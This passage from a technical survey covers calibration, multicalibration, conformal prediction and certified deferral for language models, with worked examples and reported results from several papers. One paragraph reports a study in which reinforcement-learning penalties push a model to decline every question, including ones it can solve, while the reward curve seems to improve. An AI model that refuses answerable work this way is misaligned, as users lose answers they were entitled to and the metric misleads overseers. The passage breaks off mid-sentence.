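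Fedorova and colleagues point out that averages within topics can hide errors, just as the overall average can. They calibrated confidence within topics for Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. On computer-security questions, answers with a confidence of 70–80% then looked well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the written reasoning included several serious candidate answers, compared with 90.6% for the rest. Mean confidence was about 76% in both groups.

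The groups are small, with 53 answers in the more accurate one and, judging from the percentages, 34 in the other, of which 17 were right. The difference of 41 points is still more than four standard errors, although the researchers chose this case as an illustration from 39 topics and ten properties of the reasoning. Before any correction by group, the model was overconfident when its reasoning expressed uncertainty and underconfident when it didn't. This held in all six topics that the researchers plotted for the highest confidence range, so the effect wasn't unique to computer security.

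The researchers had a larger model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently. Each question defined a group. The method assumes only that visible features of the reasoning are related to errors, not that the reasoning faithfully describes how the model that wrote it reached its answer. The table gives the Brier scores on four question sets (lower is better).

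| Correction fitted on | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Improvement over topics alone | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

These improvements are averages, and the worst topic didn't consistently benefit. On PopQA, which asks about less well-known facts, correcting all answers together left one topic with a typical gap of 66 points. Correcting by topic reduced the worst gap to 30 points, and adding the reasoning groups left it at 31. These gaps are probably partly noise, because the smallest topics had only about 40 test answers, spread over as many as ten confidence levels. In such a topic, even perfectly calibrated scores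 could show a squared error of about 0.04, equivalent to a gap of 20 points. The test is therefore too small to show whether rare topics are well calibrated.

In another experiment, on unsafe responses rather than wrong answers, adding the ten reasoning groups and five safety groups to the topics lowered the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.102, but the worst topic's squared error rose from 0.068 to 0.106. The increase could be due to chance, but a developer who looked only at the Brier score would have chosen the version with the higher measured error in its worst topic.

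### Who chooses the groups

Multicalibration protects only the groups in its collection, and the group that causes an accident may be one that nobody thought to include. The original proposal, by Hebert-Johnson and colleagues, partly solves this problem by including every group that some rule in a chosen class of computations can pick out. Nobody has to think of each group individually. With 100 yes-or-no features of a message, for example, the combinations of up to four conditions define about 64 million groups.

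With richer classes of groups, a computer can no longer check every group in turn. It needs a learning algorithm that can find a group whose membership is related to the remaining errors whenever the class contains one, and this search can be computationally hard.

Groups can also come from the data. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, convert each question and answer into a vector that represents its meaning, repeatedly split the space of vectors, and calibrate within each resulting region. Fedorova and colleagues' results offer some evidence that calibrating within one set of groups can improve calibration within another. On PopQA, a correction that used the reasoning groups but no topic information reduced the worst topic's typical gap from 66 to 44 points.

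Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) note in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that nearly any imperfect predictor is miscalibrated on at least one group, the inputs it gets wrong. Calibration within every conceivable group would therefore require a system that makes no mistakes. Any achievable form of group calibration leaves some groups out, and the choice of features or clusters determines which.

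Learned groups can also be too broad. Suppose a clustering method puts the 1,000 dialect messages into a cluster with 9,000 ordinary ones. The cluster's accuracy is about 93.6%, only 5.4 points below the reported 99%. Because the cluster contains 10% of all inputs, its typical gap can be as large as 10 points at $\alpha = 0.001$, so the algorithm leaves the reported confidence unchanged. Under a stricter tolerance, the algorithm would lower the confidence of all 10,000 messages to 93.6%. The system would then be underconfident on the ordinary messages and still overconfident by 54 points on the dialect messages.

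Large or learned collections therefore help most with fairly common groups that nobody had noticed. They can't help with a kind of input that is absent from the labelled data, or that the system can't recognise when it has to answer. Detommaso and colleagues also warn that their guarantees apply only to prompts distributed like those in the calibration data, not to adversarial ones.

### The cost in labelled data

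Many groups cost surprisingly little, while rare ones cost a great deal. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows why. To estimate the accuracy in $k$ patches at once, each to within $\varepsilon$ and all with probability $1-\delta$, each patch needs about

$$n = \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

labelled answers. For an error of 5 points and 95% statistical confidence, one patch needs about 740 answers. Ten confidence levels in each of the 64 million groups make 640 million patches, but the number of answers per patch rises only to about 4,800, because $k$ enters through its logarithm. (The calculation assumes that the patches are fixed in advance. The algorithm chooses later patches after seeing the data, so it needs somewhat more.)

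If a group makes up 0.1% of inputs and its answers are spread evenly over the ten levels, filling its patches by random sampling would take 48 million labelled answers. If someone had named this group beforehand, the developer could collect cases from it directly, and about 12,000 would be enough. Having to name a dangerous group in advance is a limitation of the method, but doing so can greatly reduce the number of labels needed for a rare group. Even then, an error of 5 points is coarse, and verifying very low failure rates takes far larger samples.

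Developers often work with much less data. Manggala and colleagues suggest at least 50 labelled answers per region. With 50 answers and 80% accuracy, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points. They warn that very fine partitions leave too few answers in each region and lead to overfitting. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of samples any algorithm needs. The bound holds even for a small collection of groups, whose size grows as the fourth power of the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$.

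The labels also have to come from the population where the correction will be used. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted a correction by topic on MMLU and applied it to PopQA, the Brier score was 0.468, worse than the 0.382 without correction. Qwen3-8B answers 83% of the MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of those in PopQA. Corrections that included reasoning groups did better than corrections by topic alone in all twelve transfers between question sets. Including reasoning groups in the transfer from MMLU to PopQA gave a score of 0.259, still more than twice the 0.109 of a correction fitted on PopQA itself.

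Multicalibration algorithms help some models more than others. Hansen and colleagues ran them more than 45,000 times on tables, images and text, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset. The algorithms did not significantly improve the worst group's calibration for small neural networks on tabular data, which were already well calibrated. They helped more with images and text, reducing the worst group's calibration error in five of six cases, at best from 0.07 to 0.02.

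Simpler methods sometimes did at least as well. For a language model that detected toxic comments, patching reduced the worst group's error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression, which fits a single rising curve from scores to accuracy regardless of group, reduced it to 0.032. Patching can also take labelled data away from training. On a mortgage dataset, achieving the lowest worst-group error required holding back 40% of the training data, which lowered accuracy by about 2%. Most of the groups tested were broad, such as older people or comments that mention Muslims. Ordinary calibration may be enough for groups like these, but the experiments provide little evidence about groups as rare as one input in a thousand.

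## Guarantees for each individual input

Since rare groups get so little protection, one might ask for a pointwise guarantee, which holds for every single input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. If the predictions have 95% coverage on average, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, provided these patients are no more than 5% of the total. A group guarantee for the under-25s would rule this out, but the predictions could still be wrong for every young patient with a rare condition. A pointwise guarantee would rule that out too, because it requires 95% coverage for each patient.

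| Guarantee | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Average | $P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$ |
| Group | $P(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in g) \ge 1-\alpha$ for each chosen group $g$ |
| Pointwise | $P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha$ for every input $x$ |

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ the right answer, $C(X)$ the prediction set and $\alpha$ the accepted error rate. In all three rows, the probability also averages over the method's random draw of labelled cases.

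### Why pointwise coverage needs assumptions

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can have pointwise coverage for every possible population, because an input missing from the method's data could follow any rule.

Take an input $x$ that makes up a share $q$ of all inputs, and any candidate answer $y$. Now imagine a second population that is identical to the real one except that the right answer to $x$ is always $y$. A method with $n$ labelled cases can notice the difference only if $x$ is among them, which has a probability of at most $nq$. In the second population, the set for $x$ must contain $y$ with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. In the real population, therefore,

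$$P(y \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \alpha - nq.$$

This holds for every candidate answer, however absurd. Suppose the four-label moderator has 10,000 labelled messages and receives a new message that occurs once in ten million, so $nq$ is 0.001. With 90% pointwise coverage, it would have to return an average of 3.6 of the four labels. It could do as well without reading the message, by returning all four labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. When the answer is a number, such as a change in blood pressure, the average length of the interval is infinite.

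The original theorem concerns continuous inputs, where no exact value repeats. Text is discrete, but *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to discrete inputs that are rare compared with $1/n$. Most prompts longer than a few words are probably that rare. If there are only a few possible inputs and each occurs often, a developer can calibrate each one separately and get pointwise coverage.

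Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a method with this guarantee also cannot return small sets for well-behaved populations and large ones only for strange populations. The bound applies to the real population, however simple it is, because the guarantee must hold for strange ones too.

In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (August 2026), Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas restate the theorem in terms of statistical tests. A prediction set contains the candidate answers that some test does not reject. Pointwise coverage requires the test to reject the right answer with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the population. The authors prove that, for an input that never repeats, such a test also rejects a randomly chosen candidate with probability at most $\alpha$, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The proof is short and uses a 1955 theorem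 about tests.

The same limit applies to confidence scores. If the system's answer to an unseen input could be either certainly right or certainly wrong, and the labelled data are the same in both cases, the score is also the same, so it must be off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

### Coverage for every group above a minimum size

A weaker goal is coverage of $1-\alpha$ within every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of inputs, without listing the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues show that average coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$ is enough. For any such group $g$,

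$$\alpha\delta \;\ge\; P(\text{miss}) \;\ge\; P(X \in g)\,P(\text{miss} \mid X \in g) \;\ge\; \delta\,P(\text{miss} \mid X \in g),$$

where a miss is a set without the right answer. Dividing by $\delta$ gives a miss rate of at most $\alpha$ in the group. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the required average coverage is 99.9%.

In the 100,000-answer example, sets that contain only the system's own answer have 99% coverage on average, but only 40% on the 1,000 dialect messages. Raising average coverage to 99.9% would leave at most 100 sets without the right answer, so coverage on the dialect would be at least 90% even if all 100 were dialect messages. But the sets would then have to include the right answer in at least 900 of the 1,000 cases where the system is wrong. In each of these cases the system gives its own answer a probability of 99%, so the right answer gets at most 1%. Using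 one threshold for all messages, low enough to include such answers, may also add many wrong ones to the sets for ordinary messages.

For numerical predictions, how much wider the interval must be at a higher confidence level depends on how often large errors occur. A 99.9% interval is twice as wide as a 90% interval if errors follow a normal distribution, and 5.5 times as wide if they follow a distribution with heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). At 99.9%, the method also needs at least 999 held-out cases before it can exclude any answers, compared with nine at 90%.

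Other methods can't meet this goal with much smaller sets. Barber and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average set size for any method that meets it in every population where no exact input repeats. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound implies that the sets must on average be at least 90% as large as the smallest possible sets with 99.9% average coverage. Building those smallest sets would require knowing the whole population, so even a better model or algorithm can't get below the bound.

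### What restores useful guarantees

Assumptions about the population can make pointwise coverage possible. If the answer is a linear function of the input plus normally distributed noise of constant size, the standard textbook prediction interval has exactly the chosen coverage at every input, but this guarantee depends on the assumption being true. A weaker assumption is smoothness, which means that similar inputs have similar distributions of answers. Pointwise coverage then holds only approximately, and only as the number of labelled cases grows without limit. Smoothness is doubtful for text, where adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer.

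A developer can instead fix the groups in advance and compute a separate threshold for each. This requires only exchangeability, and the groups can depend on the right answer as well as on the input. In the moderation example, a threshold computed from threats alone ensures that the label "threat" is in the set for at least 95% of real threats. But with fewer than 19 labelled threats, the method has to add that label to every set.

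Barber and colleagues also allow overlapping groups. For each input, their method takes the largest threshold required by any sufficiently common group that contains it. Whether the resulting sets are useful depends on how flexible the collection of groups is. Suppose each prompt is represented by 768 numbers, a common size, and the groups are all the sets of prompts within some distance of a point. With 383 or fewer labelled cases, no method can do better than the inefficient solution above. The researchers' condition for nearly optimal sets contains an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1 and $\delta$ were 0.01, the condition would require over 20 million held-out cases.

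Gibbs, Cherian and Candès proposed a more general approach in 2023, which Duchi and colleagues summarise. It requires

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(X)\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\bigr)\bigr] = 0$$

for every weighting $w$ in a chosen family. A constant weight gives average coverage, and a weight of 1 inside a group and 0 outside it gives group coverage. A weight that rises with a message's length protects against a future in which long messages are more common. If the family contained every possible weighting, the requirement would amount to pointwise coverage, which is why the developer has to keep the family small. Exact equality also requires some randomness in the sets, and the penalties that keep a rich family from overfitting introduce a deviation from the target. Deliberate attacks can fall outside any such family and call for robust prediction sets, which are built to withstand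 a stated threat model.

### Adaptive thresholds for factual claims

Another approach keeps only the average guarantee but adjusts the threshold to each input, in the hope of making coverage more even. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, April 2026) applies this idea to long answers. The method deletes doubtful claims, aiming for an 80% probability that every remaining claim in a text is true. It has four steps.

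1. Split each generated text into single claims and give each claim an uncertainty score based on the model's token probabilities.
2. For each labelled text, find the cutoff at which the first false claim would slip through.
3. On one part of the labelled texts, train a small neural network to predict a suitable cutoff from the prompt.
4. On another part, find the one factor by which to multiply all the predicted cutoffs so that 80% of texts end up free of false claims.

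Each model wrote 300 texts in each of eight categories, such as biographies, landmarks and artworks. GPT-4o labelled the claims. The table gives the lowest and highest share of error-free texts in any category, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for all prompts | 73–86% | 65–88% |
| Adaptive cutoff | 79–82% | 78–81% |
| Separate cutoff for each category | 80–81% | 79–81% |

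With a single cutoff, Gemma's texts about artworks were error-free only 65% of the time, although the average over all categories was close to 80%. The adaptive method raised this to 81% without being told the category of the prompt. At a target of 95%, it also raised Mistral's result for landmarks from 91% to 95%.

Both methods deleted about 82% of Mistral's true claims and 81% of Gemma's. A text with no claims left counts as error-free. The adaptive method mostly shifted deletions from easy categories to hard ones. Its results also varied more, by about 6 percentage points from one split to the next in a typical category. Part of this variation is noise from testing on only about 90 texts per category, but a single deployment could probably miss its target in some category by a few points.

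Rubashevskii and colleagues observed even results across categories but proved only the average guarantee. The test also suits the method, because the eight categories form clearly separate clusters in the representation from which the network predicts the cutoff. The experiment doesn't measure how well the method works on rare kinds of prompts within a category, where the network would have few examples to learn from.

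### Whether a single input has an error probability

Pointwise coverage refers to the probability of an error on one particular input, but that probability depends on how much the description of the input includes. In the 100,000-answer example, the chance that the system is right about a certain message is 99% if one knows only that it is one of the 100,000, and 40% if one also knows that it is in the rare dialect. Knowing that the sender was joking might change the number again. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A case belongs to many classes with different error rates, and the data alone don't determine which class is the right one.

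A complete enough description of an input leaves no uncertainty about the outcome. For example, if the text of a question determines the right answer and the model always gives the same response, the probability of an error is either 0 or 1. Pointwise coverage is still meaningful in this case because the held-out cases are random. It requires the set for this question to contain the right answer for at least 90% of the samples of held-out cases that a developer might have drawn. If the model samples its responses, it also has an error rate on a single question, which a developer who knows the right answer can measure by asking repeatedly. But this rate reflects only how much the model's responses vary. A model that repeats one mistake every time has an error rate of 100% on that question, even if it is right on almost all similar ones.

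The problem matters in practice when a person knows things that the model doesn't. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who assesses skin conditions remotely with the help of an image model. The model's probabilities may be perfectly calibrated for photographs and still be wrong for a patient whose history the doctor has heard. The potential loss from following the model is greatest when the photograph is uninformative and the doctor's knowledge settles the diagnosis. A predictor calibrated with respect to both the photograph and the patient's history would serve the doctor best. This kind of calibration is a form of multicalibration.

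The patient may therefore have no single correct error probability, but a reference class defined by everything the doctor knows at the time of the decision is more relevant than the class of all patients. The narrower class gives the developer fewer labelled cases for estimating its error rate.

### Decisions based on average coverage alone

Hullman and colleagues note that applied researchers sometimes describe conformal prediction as a personalised measure of uncertainty. Someone who makes this mistake would take the set {benign, harassment} from a moderator with 95% coverage to mean a 5% chance of a threat or self-harm, but the risk for that message could be much higher. If sets omit the correct label at an average rate of $\alpha$, the rate could be as high as $\alpha/m$ for a recognisable kind of message that makes up a share $m$ of the total. At 95% coverage, half of the sets could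 be wrong for a kind that makes up 10% of messages.

A prediction set also doesn't rank its members, so there is no single best way to use it to minimise expected loss. For a cautious decision-maker there is a definite rule, which Hullman and colleagues take from work by Kiyani and colleagues. If only the average coverage is known, the best way to limit the loss in a share $1-\alpha$ of cases is to choose the action whose worst result over the set is least bad:

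$$a^*(C) = \arg\min_{a}\,\max_{y \in C}\,L(a, y)$$

where $L(a,y)$ is the loss from action $a$ when the right answer is $y$. If the set for a photograph contains a harmless rash, Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin, the doctor would probably refer the patient to a specialist. But the limit on the loss is itself an average guarantee, and the cases in which it fails could all be patients of one kind.

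Not knowing where the misses fall also makes precautions more expensive. Suppose a moderator's sets miss the right label for 50 of 1,000 messages, each undetected miss costs $1,000, and a human check that always finds the right label costs $20. Checking nothing costs $50,000 and checking everything costs $20,000, so an organisation that knows only the average would save money by checking everything. If it knew that all 50 misses fell within a recognisable tenth of the messages, it could check only those 100 for $2,000.

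## Error limits for answers given without human review

Human review costs money, so organisations usually reserve it for doubtful cases. The system answers alone when its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise defers to a person. Two numbers describe the result, the answer rate $A$ and the error rate $R$ among the accepted answers:

$$A(\tau) = P(\text{confidence} \ge \tau), \qquad R(\tau) = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \tau)$$

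The three-level system from the first section offers three options.

| Threshold | Answer rate | Errors among accepted answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 6 of 60 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 15 of 90 | 16.7% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 18 of 100 | 18% |

### Why recalibration leaves the trade-off unchanged

Suppose a developer finds this system overconfident and subtracts 5 percentage points from every confidence score. The ECE falls from 0.060 to 0.020, but only the first column of the table changes.

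Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that a strictly increasing recalibration, meaning one that keeps every higher score above every lower one, doesn't change which sets of answers a system can accept by setting a confidence threshold. If the threshold is recalibrated along with the scores, every answer stays on the same side of it, so the system accepts the same answers and makes the same errors. Any threshold on the new scale also corresponds to one on the old scale, so recalibration adds no new options. A lower expected calibration error (ECE) alone therefore doesn't make deferral safer.

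A recalibration that merges confidence levels can even reduce the developer's choice of answer rates. Perfect calibration would move the 95% level to 90% and both other levels to 70%. The ECE would then be zero, but the developer could no longer choose the 90% answer rate.

Calibrated scores still make it easier to set a threshold, but reducing errors at a given answer rate requires a better ranking of the answers. A perfect ranking would put the system's 82 right answers first, so it could answer 82% of questions without a single error. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the smallest share of inputs that any system must decline to bring an average loss of $\mu$ down to a limit $\alpha$:

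$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{M - \alpha}$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible loss, which is 1 if one simply counts errors. With an 18% error rate and a 10% limit, the minimum share to decline is 8.9%. The three-level system has to decline 40%, and the difference comes from its imperfect ranking.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, reach a similar conclusion from experiments with images and text. Rescaling the scores did little to close the gap to a perfect ranking, but methods that used more information about each input could reorder the answers. Temperature scaling can reorder them slightly when there are three or more possible labels, because the change in each input's top probability depends on all the other labels' scores.

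### Certifying an error rate from labelled cases

The 10% error rate in the table comes from only 60 accepted answers, so the true rate could be higher. A risk certificate is an upper bound on the true rate that holds with a stated statistical confidence. The Clopper–Pearson method computes one from the number of accepted labelled cases $n$ and the number of errors among them $k$. It finds the error rate $r$ at which a sample with so few errors would be just improbable enough to rule out:

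$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} r^j (1-r)^{n-j} = \delta$$

For 95% statistical confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. Six errors in 60 answers give an upper bound of 18.8%, almost twice the observed rate.

If there are no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-r)^n = \delta$, so the bound is $1 - \delta^{1/n}$. This is 1.5% for 200 accepted answers and 4.9% for 60. For 60 answers, Hoeffding's inequality gives 15.8%, since it does not use the fact that the observed rate is zero. Certifying a limit of 1% requires at least 299 accepted answers, all correct, and certifying a limit near one in a million requires millions of them.

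These bounds assume that the developer fixed the threshold before seeing the labels. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors will tend to pick one that had few errors in this sample partly by chance. The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of candidate thresholds, which keeps the chance that any bound fails below 5%. With 20 candidates, the bound for 200 error-free answers rises from 1.5% to 3.0%. For the three-level system, correcting for three candidates raises the bound at the strictest threshold from 18.8% to about 21%, so the system no longer meets a 20% limit.

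If no threshold meets the error limit, the procedure should return none. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) includes this outcome in its method, and the system then defers every input.

The certificate assumes that deployment cases are independent draws from the same population as the labelled cases. It also limits only the average error rate over all accepted answers. In the 100,000-answer example, a developer with enough data could certify an error rate close to 1% even though the system is wrong on 60% of the dialect messages.

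### Certificates for eleven small models

Shen tested this procedure on eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which is designed to attract popular misconceptions. Shen used 200 labelled questions from each set to recalibrate the scores and choose a threshold, then tested on the remaining 1,271 ARC-Challenge and 617 TruthfulQA questions. The right option always came first in the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, so Shen shuffled the options before testing to prevent a model from getting a perfect score by always choosing "A".

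The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both question sets, even where fewer than 30% of answers were right. Temperature scaling couldn't correct this for eight of the 22 model and question set pairs, because it never moves a confidence from above 50% to below it, and the models were right less than half the time in those pairs. Platt scaling, which also shifts the scores up or down, reduced the expected calibration error to between 0.015 and 0.116.

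Only three of the 22 pairs received a certificate for a 20% error limit, and none did for 10%.

| Certified at a 20% limit | Answer rate | Error rate on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest ECE after Platt scaling, 0.015 on the science questions, but did not get a certificate. It answered 25% of those questions wrong, and its scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55. Qwen2.5-14B got a certificate on the misconceptions set despite a higher ECE of 0.071. It answered one legal question in that set, about domestic violence, wrong with 90% confidence. Recalibration lowered this confidence to 69.6%, just below the certified threshold of 70.2%, so the system deferred.

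The lack of certificates at 10% is partly due to the small sample. If a system accepts all 200 questions and the developer considers 20 thresholds, it can make at most eight errors, or 4%, and still be certified at 10%. Qwen2.5-14B had a true error rate of about 8% on the science questions, which would mean about 16 errors in 200. Certifying it would probably take around 2,000 labelled questions. Chance also affects which systems are certified. Gemma3-12B got no certificate at 20%, although it answered slightly more of the science test questions correctly than the certified Qwen2.5-7B.

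Thresholds also didn't carry over from one question set to the other. Shen applied five models' thresholds from the science questions to the misconception questions, and all five models exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

### Whether models can apply the threshold themselves

A developer could tell the model the penalty for an error instead of applying an external threshold, using the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which declining to answer scores zero. A penalty of $\lambda$ points per error corresponds to a confidence threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 99% for a penalty of 100.

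Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models this scoring rule with penalties of up to 100. The models almost never declined to answer, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

The researchers then applied the correct threshold to the stated confidences outside the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's score, divided by $1+\lambda$ to make penalties comparable, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. But all ten scores stayed negative, so declining every question would have scored higher. The models' stated confidence was far too high on these questions, with ECEs of 0.47 to 0.85, and a correct threshold can't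 make up for that without recalibration.

Stronger models become more cautious as the stakes rise, but not cautious enough. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of Kalai and colleagues' work on why models guess, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a system that always declines.

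Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that confidence influences whether language models answer or decline a question. When they altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B to raise its confidence, it declined less often, and when they lowered its confidence, it declined more often. The four models they analysed also responded to the confidence thresholds they were told to use. The difficulty seems to lie in applying the right threshold. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer above 10% confidence, although even a random guess among the four options would be right 25% of the time.

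A high rate of declining can reflect the prompt's wording rather than caution, so measuring that rate alone can be misleading. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point.

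Moon also tried an external threshold on recalibrated confidence. The share of questions answered fell as intended, from 46% at a 50% threshold to 4% at a 90% threshold. But when Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another set about less well-known facts, the system did worse than it would have by declining every question.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows that using reinforcement learning with penalties for errors to train a model to decline can push it towards declining everything, including questions it can still solve. The average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so the training curve appears to show improvement. The paper proposes training the model to report its confidence accurately and applying the threshold outside the model after training.

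### Limits on losses instead of errors

An error count treats a misspelt name and a missed threat alike. Conformal risk control extends the conformal method from coverage to losses of different sizes. The loss needs a known maximum $B$ and must not increase when the system becomes more cautious. The developer takes $n$ held-out cases, adds one imaginary case with the maximum loss, and picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

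$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $L_i(\tau)$ is the loss on case $i$ at threshold $\tau$. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next input is at most $\alpha$. For example, if 1,000 held-out cases have a total loss of 1,000 and no loss can exceed 100, the left-hand side is just under 1.1.

Deferred inputs count as zero loss here, so the limit applies to the average loss over all inputs, not over accepted answers. A system that answers 10% of inputs and gets half of those answers wrong has an error rate of 5% over all inputs. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this by bounding three quantities at once: the average loss on accepted answers, the answer rate, and the overall benefit of deploying the system. Its bounds hold with a chosen statistical confidence, whereas the guarantee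 from ordinary conformal risk control is an average over the held-out samples a developer might have drawn.

A limit on the mean loss allows rare large losses if most answers cause no loss. Two other measures describe this tail risk. The 99% quantile is the smallest value that at least 99% of losses don't exceed. Conditional value at risk at the same level is the mean of the worst 1% of losses.

| Losses among 1,000 answers | Mean | 99% quantile | Mean of the worst 1% |
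|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer costs 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten answers cost 100 each | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| One answer costs 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

A limit on the quantile would favour the second and third systems over the first, because it ignores how bad the worst 1% of outcomes are. Conditional value at risk does reflect their size, but it can't distinguish ten losses of 100 from one loss of 1,000. To tell them apart, one would have to look at the worst 0.1%. In general, for a loss $L$ and a tail that makes up a share $\beta$ of cases, conditional value at risk is

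$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = \min_{c}\left\{c + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(L-c,\,0)\bigr]\right\}.$$

In the second system, setting $c$ to zero gives 1/0.01, or 100.

A limit on the mean loss over the worst share $\beta$ of inputs also protects groups that nobody has listed, because no group with at least a share $\beta$ of inputs can have a higher mean loss. The protection is weak if the loss only counts errors, because at an error rate of 1% the worst 1% of answers are all wrong and their mean loss is already at its maximum.

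Tail limits need a lot of data because few cases fall in the tail. Suppose 1,000 labelled answers caused no loss, and no loss can exceed 100. By the Clopper–Pearson bound, up to 0.3% of answers could still cause a loss, at 95% statistical confidence. If each of those caused a loss of 100, the mean loss over the worst 1% of answers would be 30. If the developer doesn't know the largest possible loss, no sample can bound this mean without further assumptions.

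### Learning rules that forbid wrong answers

As the penalty for an error grows, the threshold $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ approaches 100%. Li, Littman and Walsh studied this extreme in 2008 under the name "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. The learner must either predict correctly or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the right answer and can learn from it. The aim is to say "I don't know" as rarely as possible. (When answers are numbers or the data are noisy, the rule allows a small tolerance and a small probability of failure.)

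Suppose a moderator knows that exactly one of 1,000 phrases marks a message as dangerous, but not which one. A KWIK learner keeps a list of the phrases that could still be the dangerous one and answers only when every possibility on the list leads to the same answer. Each time it says "I don't know", it either finds the dangerous phrase or crosses a harmless one off the list. It therefore says "I don't know" at most 999 times and never makes an error, whatever order the messages arrive in. A learner that called every new phrase safe would make only one error, but that error would be calling the dangerous phrase safe.

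This guarantee holds for every input and doesn't require future messages to resemble past ones, but the true rule must be among those the learner considers. If two phrases are dangerous and the learner considers only rules with one, it stops looking after finding the first and calls the second safe with complete certainty. The list of possible rules must also be small enough to work through. In *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012), for example, KWIK methods can learn the conditions under which an action works only if a known constant limits their size.

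*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes a relaxed version by Sayedi and colleagues that permits a fixed number of errors. Its own method drops the assumption that the true rule is among the candidates. The guarantee limits only how much the learner's total loss can exceed that of the best candidate rule, so individual errors are possible.

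## Confidence under adversarial inputs and changed conditions

Most of the guarantees so far assume that labelled cases and deployment cases are exchangeable. This assumption can fail in three ways, each needing a different remedy.

First, the mix of inputs can change while the system behaves as before on each kind of input. Suppose the rare dialect in the 100,000-answer example grows from 1% to 10% of messages. The system is still right on 40% of dialect messages and 99.6% of the others, but its overall accuracy falls from 99% to 93.6% while its confidence stays at 99%. A developer who knows how the mix has changed can correct for it without new labels. As Hu and Su (2026) explain in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, a weighted form of conformal prediction restores coverage by giving each held-out case the weight

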